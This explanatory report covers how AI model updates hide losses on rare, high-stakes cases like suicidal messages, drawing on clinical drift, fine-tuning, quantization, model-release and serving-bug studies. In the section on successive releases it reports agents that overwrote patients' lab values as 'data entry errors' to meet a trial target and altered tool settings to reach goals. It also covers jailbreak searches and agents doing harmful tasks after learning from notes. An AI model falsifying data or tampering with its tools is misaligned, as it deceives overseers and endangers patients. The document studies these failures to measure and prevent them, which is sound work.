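# Detecting when an AI model gets worse in rare, high-stakes cases

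## Why a steady average can hide a serious loss

Companies that run AI models often retrain them, rewrite their standing instructions or replace them with successors. Before releasing a new version, they check that it does at least as well as the old one. They usually use a headline metric, a score averaged over all test cases or all traffic, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly. A rare high-stakes case is a kind of input that makes up a very small share of traffic but where a bad answer can do serious harm, such as a message from someone thinking about suicide or a question about the dose of a dangerous drug. A new version can score higher than the old one on the headline metric and still handle these cases worse. Hospitals ran into a related problem earlier with statistical models that estimate a patient's risk of dying or falling ill, and they developed ways to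 watch for it.

The loss stays hidden for a simple arithmetical reason. Suppose that 0.05% of the messages a chatbot receives show signs of suicidal thinking, which is the share that OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives for ChatGPT. Suppose also that an update raises the share of bad answers to those messages from 5% to 20% (both rates are invented for the example). The overall rate of bad answers then rises by

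0.0005 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.000075,

or 0.0075 percentage points. Out of every 100,000 messages, 7.5 more get a bad answer. If 2% of all answers were bad before the update, 2.0075% are bad after it, and a dashboard that rounds to one decimal place does not move. For the people in crisis, the risk of a bad answer has quadrupled.

An unrelated improvement can easily hide the loss. If the same update lowers the bad-answer rate on all other messages by 0.1 percentage points, the overall rate still falls by about 0.09 points, even counting the crisis failures. When the mix of traffic stays the same, the change in the average is the sum, over all kinds of input, of each kind's share of traffic times the change in its error rate. Severity is not part of this calculation, so a bad answer to a person in crisis counts as much as a bad restaurant tip.

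Random sampling makes the loss even harder to detect. A random sample of 10,000 messages contains about five that show signs of suicidal thinking, and the expected number of bad answers to those five rises from 0.25 to 1. This raises the overall rate of bad answers by only 0.0075 percentage points. When the overall rate is 2%, the standard error for a sample of this size is about 0.14 percentage points, nearly nineteen times the increase.

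The obvious remedy is to score the crisis messages separately. A defined subset of inputs or users with its own score is called a slice (in medicine, a subgroup). In the example, the slice is messages with signs of suicidal thinking, and its prevalence, or share of the whole, is 0.05%. A grader, which can be a model or a person, labels each answer as acceptable or not. OpenAI, for instance, uses language models to check whether ChatGPT's answers contain anything that its policies disallow. Human graders are imperfect too. The clinicians who rated answers about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

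In practice, a model's score on one slice of a test can fall while its average rises. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested three successive OpenAI models on 500 graduate-level knowledge questions. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average rose from 63.4% to 65.7%, while the score on the 57 medicine questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1%. With so few questions, the drop may be due to the particular ones used, and the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 74.4% on them. But someone who read only the average would not have known to investigate the drop.

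### Drift and regression

A model can get worse without being altered if the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them change over time. This is called drift, and it is the usual problem in hospitals. One example is EuroSCORE, which estimates a heart-surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8% over that period, while the model's average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Anaesthesia and postoperative care had improved, the patients were older, and surgeons did fewer isolated bypass operations.

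EuroSCORE's calibration failed. Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match the frequencies that follow. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% die. Discrimination is how well a model ranks higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones, and it can be excellent even if every predicted risk is double the true risk. The usual measure of discrimination, the c-statistic, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is a coin toss, 1 is perfect). EuroSCORE's c-statistic moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. A hospital using the c-statistic as its main metric would have seen nothing wrong while the ratio of predicted to actual risk rose from 1.4 to 2.7.

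Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found a similar sequence in four AI systems in clinical use at one large healthcare organisation. Calibration worsened in all four, often before discrimination detectably changed. The study excluded systems whose operators had retrained them or moved their thresholds, so a new model cannot explain the decline. The decline tracked changes in workflow, such as missing or late inputs, more closely than changes in the patient population.

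*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies drift by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a clinic starts to see older patients. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. For example, after a new guideline, doctors may give a different diagnosis to patients whose records look the same as before.

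A regression, by contrast, is a loss of performance caused by a change to the model or the system around it. This is the usual problem for language-model developers, who make such changes all the time. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) reports that putting irrelevant text in front of benchmark questions hardly changed overall accuracy. Yet even meaningless strings of pseudo-words markedly shifted the models' answers on a small fraction of questions, for the worse on some and for the better on others. A developer who lengthens a chatbot's instructions or adds search results to each request is making roughly this kind of change. Because the affected questions differed largely from model to model, a list of the old model's fragile questions is a poor guide to the new model's.

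A developer who suspects a regression can run the old and new versions of the model on identical inputs, and any difference beyond chance comes from the update. Drift cannot be tested this way because the model stays the same while the cases it handles change. Given the patient records of 2001, EuroSCORE would return the same predictions in 2011 as it did in 2001. The patients and their care have changed, so a hospital can only compare one year's patients with another's and argue about what else was different. Developers can check for regressions routinely with a frozen reference set, which is a fixed collection of test cases, say 500 conversations with people in crisis, that they run unchanged on every version. Such a set cannot reveal drift because its cases do not change after they are collected.

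Xu and Wu ran the experiment with 900 public test questions on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model name between runs. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so Xu and Wu asked each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the change passed a significance test and the chance of a correct answer moved by at least 20 percentage points. When they randomly shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, the procedure produced essentially no false alarms.

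Xu and Wu compared three pairs of models on three benchmarks, and all nine comparisons contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. The average rose in six of them, even though between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. The largest gain was 7.3 points on olympiad mathematics, where results improved on 17% of questions and deteriorated on 6%. These shares are probably higher than on ordinary traffic, because Xu and Wu picked benchmarks on which the models still succeed on some attempts and fail on others. None of the benchmarks is about people in danger, but the same mechanism applies there, since gains on some questions can hide losses on others in the average. The size of a measured loss can also depend on the grader. On the instruction-following benchmark, the score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol when the scoring program required the exact format, and by 0.04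 points when it allowed small formatting errors.

A hospital that rents its model from a vendor can have trouble telling drift from regression. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and gave a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that variation comes from the ordinary randomness of language models, but some may come from an update by the vendor, which the hospital cannot test for without access to the old version.

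### What hospital surveillance takes for granted

Clinical surveillance developed because testing a model only once had proved disappointing. The custom was to validate a risk model on patients held back from training, perhaps also on patients from a second hospital, and to treat the result as lasting. Long follow-ups, such as those of EuroSCORE, undermined that assumption. Van Calster and colleagues write that every model has an expiration date, usually unstated, and call for regular monitoring and updating. Dolin and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also stresses continued evaluation of medical software in real use.

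Medical practice lags well behind the available methods. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, reports that the strongest evidence on live monitoring comes from a small number of studies, concentrated in high-income settings and weighted towards radiology. Language-model developers can therefore borrow mostly methods from medicine, which are well understood but have a rather short record of use.

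Those methods assume one defined task. A sepsis model predicts sepsis in a known kind of patient, so "worse" has a single meaning. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that this assumption fails for general-purpose models, which summarise notes, answer questions and translate instructions without specific training for any of these tasks. Because nobody can list all the tasks, let alone monitor each one, they propose monitoring the capabilities that tasks share. In their hypothetical hospital, three summarisation tasks each show too few cases of missing information to stand out, and only the pooled count reveals that long inputs are the cause. Pooling makes such weak signals detectable, but it also brings back dilution, because a failure confined to one rare use disappears in the pooled score. Kellogg and colleagues accept that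 some very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring.

The methods also depend on learning the true outcome later, such as whether a patient developed sepsis. Even in hospitals this is not fully reliable, because labels arrive late, as Kopanitsa found, and doctors act on the model's predictions. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that if clinicians respond to a prediction and prevent the event, they change the labels later used to evaluate the model. A correct alarm can then be recorded as a false one. The problem is worse for chatbots, because the developer seldom learns what a person in crisis did after closing the conversation. A grader's opinion of the answer has to stand in for the outcome. An ordinary chat answer also has no probability attached, so there is nothing to calibrate directly.

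The last assumption is that patient groups are known. A hospital records age, sex and diagnosis, so it can split its results by group. A chatbot developer may know little about who is writing, and must usually infer from the messages themselves who belongs to the group that matters most here, people in acute distress. So none of the three assumptions holds in its usual form for general-purpose models, but their developers can run side-by-side experiments instead.

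### Losing capability and losing safety

A model can fail in a high-stakes case because of a problem with its capability or its safety. A model that gives the wrong dose of a drug lacks knowledge or has reasoned badly, which is a capability failure. A model can also have all the relevant knowledge about suicide prevention and still respond harmfully to a person in crisis. More medical knowledge does not necessarily fix this kind of safety failure.

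A model's average performance and its performance in rare, high-stakes cases can move in opposite directions in a single update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for three successive models on HealthBench Professional, a test built around clinicians' use of AI, and on simulated conversations in which an artificial user tries to draw out harmful answers. The score for the simulations is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies.

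| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for answer length | 48.1 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Self-harm conversations | 97.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Mental health conversations | 98.5% | 82.0% | 99.1% |

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the clinical score rose by 3.7 points, while the share of messages that broke policy in self-harm conversations rose from 2.3% to 13.2%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the clinical score jumped again and the mental health score recovered completely, but the self-harm score did not fully recover. One safety score therefore cannot substitute for another, even when they cover closely related topics.

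OpenAI built the conversations to be difficult and ran the models without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, so these figures do not describe what ordinary users experienced. Many things also change between model generations, so the scores cannot show that better clinical skill caused the loss of safety, but they do show that better clinical skill does not guarantee safety.

The same card has an example closer to real use. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol write new final answers, and compared the rates of disallowed content. The overall rates were about the same, but disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, while disallowed mental health responses fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

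Whether a change counts as a regression also depends on which earlier version it is measured against. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health than its predecessor, the October 2025 model, but better than the August model. A more capable model is not necessarily less safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol's across all safety evaluations, with significant gains on hard conversations about self-harm. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, so Astra's scores cannot simply be added to the table above.

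## How models lose rare behaviour between versions

GPT-5.5's lower self-harm score shows that an update can make a model less safe, but not which part of the update was responsible. A chatbot can lose rare behaviour whenever developers train the model further, compress it, replace it with a successor, let it learn from notes on past tasks, or adjust the servers and instructions around it.

### Further training

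A language model uses the same billions of numbers, called parameters, to produce every answer. Training changes them in small steps to lower the average error on the current training data. The parameters that help the model respond well to a person in crisis also help it write code and summarise emails, so a step that improves its code can make its crisis response worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

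A little algebra shows why rare behaviour is more exposed to it than common behaviour. Let pₖ be the share of the training data that belongs to kind k. Let gₖ be the gradient of the error on that kind, which is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the error fastest. A training step moves the parameters against the sum of all these gradients, each weighted by its share, with a small step size η. To a first approximation, the error on a rare kind r then changes by

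−η [ pᵣ |gᵣ|² + Σ pₖ (gᵣ · gₖ) ],

where the sum covers all the other kinds. The first term always lowers the error on the rare kind, but if crisis conversations are 0.05% of the data, it has a weight of only 0.0005. The rest of the weight is in the second term. That term lowers the error on crisis conversations when the other data push the parameters in a compatible direction, and raises it when they push the opposite way. If the new training data contain no crisis conversations, the first term vanishes and nothing corrects the damage.

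In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) measured how much less safe a model can become after further training on harmless data. They used 10,000 examples to teach Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, to refuse harmful requests. Then they trained it on one of three ordinary tasks, sent it harmful requests from three public collections, and had a second model judge the answers. The model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of the harmful requests after training on school mathematics, 46.4% after training on Python code, and 6.2% after training on the sentiment of film reviews. Unsafe answers also increased in another model, Mistral 7B.

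Models still seem to recognise dangerous requests after harmless training. *DataShield* (2026) reports that harmful and harmless prompts still produce clearly separate patterns of internal activity, but the tendency to comply goes up. This makes sense because the right response to every request in a set of mathematics problems, for example, is to carry it out, so thousands of examples reinforce complying and none reinforces refusing. Screening the data for harmful content does not help because they contain none. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies reporting that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety.

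Alssum and colleagues prevented most of the loss by using stored safety examples during mathematics training. Their preferred method mixed 250 of these examples into 5,000 mathematics problems and penalised the model for departing from its original outputs on the safety examples. The unsafe rate after training was 0.5%, and the mathematics score was 22.0% instead of 24.8%. Another method works directly on the second term of the formula. It computes gᵣ from stored safety examples and, whenever a training step on the new data conflicts with gᵣ, removes the conflicting part of the step. The unsafe rate with this method was 0.9%.

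Both methods protect only behaviour for which the developer has kept examples. A third method needs no examples because it keeps the model's internal states on the new data close to what they were before. It held the unsafe rate between 2.1% and 4.3%, so it might also protect behaviour that nobody thought to list, though Alssum and colleagues did not test that. Protection can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, which could include a nurse's question about overdose thresholds. In a harder experiment, where a tenth of the training data was harmful, the preferred method kept unsafe answers low, but the model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 1.3% without protection.

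Llama 2 is old, and its safety training in this study was modest, so a commercial model might retain its safety behaviour better. The evidence on newer models is similar but thinner. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a substantial rise in harmful answers from three models after one pass of training on a general collection of instructions and answers. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.300 after training, Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.204 and Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.224. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times what Alssum and colleagues used, and larger steps make forgetting more likely. These models also date from 2024 and are small compared with those behind the main commercial chatbots.

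*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) notes that comparing a model's average accuracy before and after training does not show how much it has forgotten, because gains on some items can offset losses on others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) instead counts the items that the model got right before a training stage and wrong afterwards. More generally, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not is called a new failure, or "negative flip". On multiple-choice tests, some new failures appear only because the old version guessed correctly, so the 2025 study adjusts its counts for chance, using the number of options and the model's accuracy before and after the training stage.

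### Compression

Developers often compress a trained model so that it runs faster or fits on cheaper hardware. The usual method is quantization, which rounds each parameter to one of a small number of values (sixteen in a 4-bit copy). In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) notes that most chat models on phones and laptops are 4-bit copies, which third parties often make with a single command. Kaya adds that people usually check only whether such a copy is still capable.

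Rounding slightly shifts a model's preferences among possible responses. This can change the response when the model has only a slight preference, but not when the preference is strong. Refusals are sensitive to these shifts because the first few words of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses. Kaya cites a comparison by Razan and Shivam in which compression broke the refusals for which the original model's preference was weakest. The preference is also likely to be weak for behaviour that received little training.

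Dutta and colleagues reported in 2024 that quantized models change individual answers while overall accuracy stays about the same. Kaya measured the effect on refusals in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The study began with 8-bit copies, which are so close to the originals that they should behave the same. The rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. Yet the verdict on whether a reply was harmful changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts in the three models. A changed verdict on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has got worse. A developer who counts new failures first needs to know how many a harmless change would produce.

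The 4-bit copies changed more, and two of them changed in opposite directions. In a test designed to make refusing harder, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of requests, against 18.0% for the original. The estimate from human labels was an increase of 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 adversarial prompts, against 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harmful ones. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

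Kaya tested whether random errors as large as the rounding errors would have the same effect by adding them to the original models. Results from individual runs shifted by several points, but the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the estimated effect, and scaling them up or down scaled it almost in proportion. So the effect depends on exactly which errors a given compression makes. With the real errors halved, the Llama model already complied 5.8 points less often, but a test of general quality would have missed the change because the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

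*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) looked for this kind of miss in 45 compressed versions of six models with up to 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest fall was 57 points when a language model counted the refusals. The worst case was a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B. Its text-similarity score rose by 8.5 points, so someone who tested safety only if quality looked suspicious would have approved it.

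Seven of the nine dangerous copies came from two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, hardly changed refusals in Kadadekar's models and did not change them in either of the two models whose refusals had shifted in Kaya's main tests. Knowing only that a copy is 4-bit is therefore not enough to judge its risk. Kadadekar also tried to identify the dangerous copies from the models' internal activity, with little success. The models' text was more useful, because dangerous copies tended to lose the standard phrases that the original used to begin its refusals. A score based on this flagged all nine and one borderline case, but Kadadekar had tuned it on the same 45 versions. The models in both studies are small, and larger ones may react differently to rounding.

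### Successive releases

A new model generation combines many changes, such as new data, architecture and safety training, so outsiders can seldom tell which change caused a loss, but they can still measure the loss. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. In each scenario, the model works as an agent in a simulated computer system and has a target that it cannot reach honestly. One scenario asks it to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. The database holds 55 patients, but 25 of them have a laboratory value just above the eligibility limit. One model labelled these values as data entry errors and overwrote them.

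Each scenario has two wordings, one that requires the result and one that only makes it attractive, so a model does up to 80 runs. A panel of language models scores each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counts as a violation. The results for the nine families were as follows.

| Family | Old | New | Change (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
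| GPT-5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen, small: 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2: 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen, large: 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
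| Gemini Pro 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

Violation rates fell in five families and rose in four, but only the rises in Grok and GPT are distinguishable from chance, with intervals that exclude zero. The average severity of the agents' conduct did fall measurably in GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. The data indicate that two families got worse on this test, but 40 scenarios are too few to say much about the violation rates of the others. The result for GPT-5.5 is consistent with the lower safety scores in OpenAI's own tests, though the two comparisons use different tests and different earlier versions. Li and colleagues did not have people check the panel's verdicts, and they caution that the scenarios are a stress test and do not estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

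Greater ability may itself cause some of these losses. Li and colleagues also compared two models of different sizes from OpenAI's open gpt-oss family. In 12.5% of the runs the smaller model behaved acceptably and the larger one did not, while in 5.0% the reverse happened. The larger model tended to investigate its surroundings more thoroughly. It read the source code of its tools, found settings it could alter and used them to reach the target, whereas the smaller model ran the tools as they were and accepted the result. In the Qwen family, however, the larger model was usually the safer one when the two differed.

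Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models. Mitra used an automated search to look for prompts that would draw harmful answers from each model, and a language model to judge the answers. The share of prompts that succeeded was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4.

Mitra warns that these figures cannot establish a trend. The search ran only three times per model. Gemma 3's results did not overlap with those of either neighbour, but chance would separate two models this completely in 2 of 20 equally likely arrangements. That gives a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs per model. Mitra has withdrawn the p-values near 0.03 reported in an earlier version of the paper, attributing them to a programming error. The judge's verdicts may also be unreliable,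 since a larger model confirmed only 74% of the harmful ones in a small audit. However, Gemma 3 also did worst when Mitra sent each model 400 standard harmful prompts without any search, which supports the pattern.

The results also differ sharply by topic. Gemma 4 has the best total, and its rate for cybercrime is 2%, down from 83% in Gemma 3. But its rate for misinformation is 53%, against 17% in Gemma 2, although the Gemma 4 figure varied greatly between runs and is only a rough estimate. Prompts that the search developed against one generation drew harmful answers from another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, so a new version can pass every test that its predecessor failed and still have new weaknesses.

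### Agents that learn from stored experience

Some agents change without a new release. After each task, these agents store a short note on what worked. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves the most relevant notes and puts them before the request. The model's parameters stay the same, but its behaviour can change because its input is different.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had agents built on seven models collect notes only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household. They then gave the agents harmful tasks and measured the share of them that the agents carried out. This share rose for all seven models on all three tests. On one set of web tasks, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. In the household, where harmful instructions could cause physical damage,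 Claude's rate rose from 30.1% to 39.0%.

Longer inputs can change a model's answers whatever they contain, as Zhang and colleagues found with meaningless text, so the content of the notes might not be the cause. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on the web tasks was then 38%, almost the same as without notes, compared with 51% with the notes in this version of the experiment. Claude's rate returned to exactly its original 17%.

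Notes about successful tasks can make an agent less safe because they explain how to get something done but are unlikely to cover when to stop. Harmless fine-tuning seems to weaken safety in much the same way, by supplying many examples of carrying out requests and none of declining them. Zhao and colleagues read through the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved either a routine procedure, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or an action that is fine in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. Adding more notes made the problem worse, even though each note was harmless on its own. When agents kept learning as they worked, unsafe behaviour rose early and did not fall back, even in trials of more than 800 steps.

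Notes about tasks the agent had refused reduced the harm, but they also made it refuse more harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues found the same trade-off when they protected safety during training.

This kind of regression happens without a new release, so a developer who tests only new versions, when the agent's memory is empty, will miss it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that developers should check safety when an agent updates its stored state and again when it reuses that state. It also points out that blocking a bad action does not remove the stored note that led to it, and that the note can cause the same behaviour later.

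### Serving, prompts and product settings

The last group of causes is in the systems that deliver a model to its users. Two accounts by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describe such failures in unusual detail. Both concern general quality and coding, and neither reports harm to people at risk, but they show how a company's tests can miss a loss of quality that affects many users.

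Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers faults from August and early September of that year. The first began on 5 August, when some requests for the company's Sonnet 4 model were sent to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

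The second fault began on 25 August, when a misconfiguration on servers with Google's AI chips sometimes gave a high probability to characters that should almost never appear. Users who wrote in English occasionally found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and programmers found obvious syntax errors in generated code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

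The third fault also arrived in late August, with new code for choosing the next word of an answer. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable words. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results because of a bug in the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chips. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the problem until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, and it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected it had also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

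Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations throughout and tried changes on small groups of users first, but none of this caught the faults. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still be correct and pass. Anthropic also admitted to relying too much on noisy evaluations. Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints pointed to no single cause, and Anthropic had no good way to match them to recent changes. Privacy rules made examples harder to find because they restrict engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported.

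Faults like these three are hardest to detect in rare, high-stakes cases, though none of them was specific to those cases. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking and 0.8% of all messages go to the wrong server, only four messages in a million will do both. Anthropic's remedies included making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the live systems, because a test on a correctly configured server cannot reveal that requests are going to the wrong one.

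The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), traces the drop in quality to three changes to Claude Code and two related products. This time the model servers worked properly. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the model's default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting had slightly lowered intelligence on most tasks and made delays much shorter. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

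The change of 26 March was meant to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier decisions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

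A larger sample would not necessarily have helped here. If every test session starts fresh and runs without a break, none includes an idle period, and running a hundred times as many tests will still miss the bug. The session's history triggered the bug regardless of what the user asked, so a developer who defines slices only by topic, such as medicine or self-harm, would also miss it.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the model's standing instructions that limited final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in performance. In a later investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation, on a task the original tests had not included, showed that the line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus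 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

Because the three changes reached different parts of the traffic at different times, they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to gradually release any change that might lower quality. It says that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the faults. Programmers who use a tool all day are well placed to notice that it has got worse, but someone who turns to a chatbot once, in a crisis, has no earlier answers for comparison and is unlikely to file a report.

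## Auditing subgroups and finding the ones nobody named

People in crisis rarely report bad answers, so a developer has to look for the groups a model serves badly. Hospitals do this with subgroup audits.

### The clinical audit

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, audited a Google tool on past scans of 45,602 women at two London centres. Two people normally read each mammogram. The study replaced the second reader with the tool, and pairs of readers settled the cases that each centre's rules sent to them.

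An audit starts with a list of groups. Warren and colleagues split the women by age, ethnicity, deprivation, breast density, X-ray machine maker, and whether this was a first or repeat screen. The auditor then chooses which error to measure. Here it could be a missed cancer, which lowers sensitivity (the share of cancers caught), or a needless recall, which lowers specificity (the share of healthy women not recalled). This choice determines how much data the audit has, because only women with cancer count towards sensitivity. Siemens machines scanned 2,347 of the women, but the sensitivity figure for that group uses just 35 cases.

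Each rate then needs a confidence interval. For a rate p measured on n cases, a rough 95% interval is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). The tool and the people working with it caught 49.2% of cancers, a low figure because the study also counted cancers found up to 39 months later. At a rate near 50%, the interval extends about 17 percentage points either way with 35 cases and about 6 with 300. Of the 29 subgroups, 25 had fewer than 300 cases.

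Finally, the auditor compares the groups with each other and the new arrangement with the old one. Overall, sensitivity with the tool was no worse than with two human readers, within a 5-point margin set in advance. On Siemens scans it was 5.7 points lower (interval −14.3 to 0), a net difference of two women in a group of 35. Warren and colleagues saw no notable differences between the subgroups, but the audit could not rule out a ten-point loss on Siemens scans.

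To compare a model's performance on different dates, a hospital repeats the audit with the same groups and the same definition of error. Dolin and colleagues propose testing whether performance has fallen since release by more than a tolerance set in advance. They consider it an open problem to find which subgroups a decline has affected most.

Groups are harder to compare when they overlap. Breast density, for example, varies by race and falls with age, so a model that performs worse on dense tissue will also look worse in younger women. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* therefore fits regression models that estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant.

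### A group hidden inside a label

All of this depends on somebody having recorded the characteristic that matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where nobody had recorded it. The paper examines a model built on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

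A radiologist then checked every pneumothorax in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The model's c-statistic was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. This gap was not visible in the overall figure of 0.87, which matched the published result. The model's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The model had apparently learned to spot the treatment, so it worked best on treated patients, who needed it least. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where one label covers several distinct groups, nobody has recorded which case belongs to which group, and the largest group dominates the score. An audit by age and sex would not have revealed the failure. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise notes that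 clinically relevant failures do not always match the data developers have.

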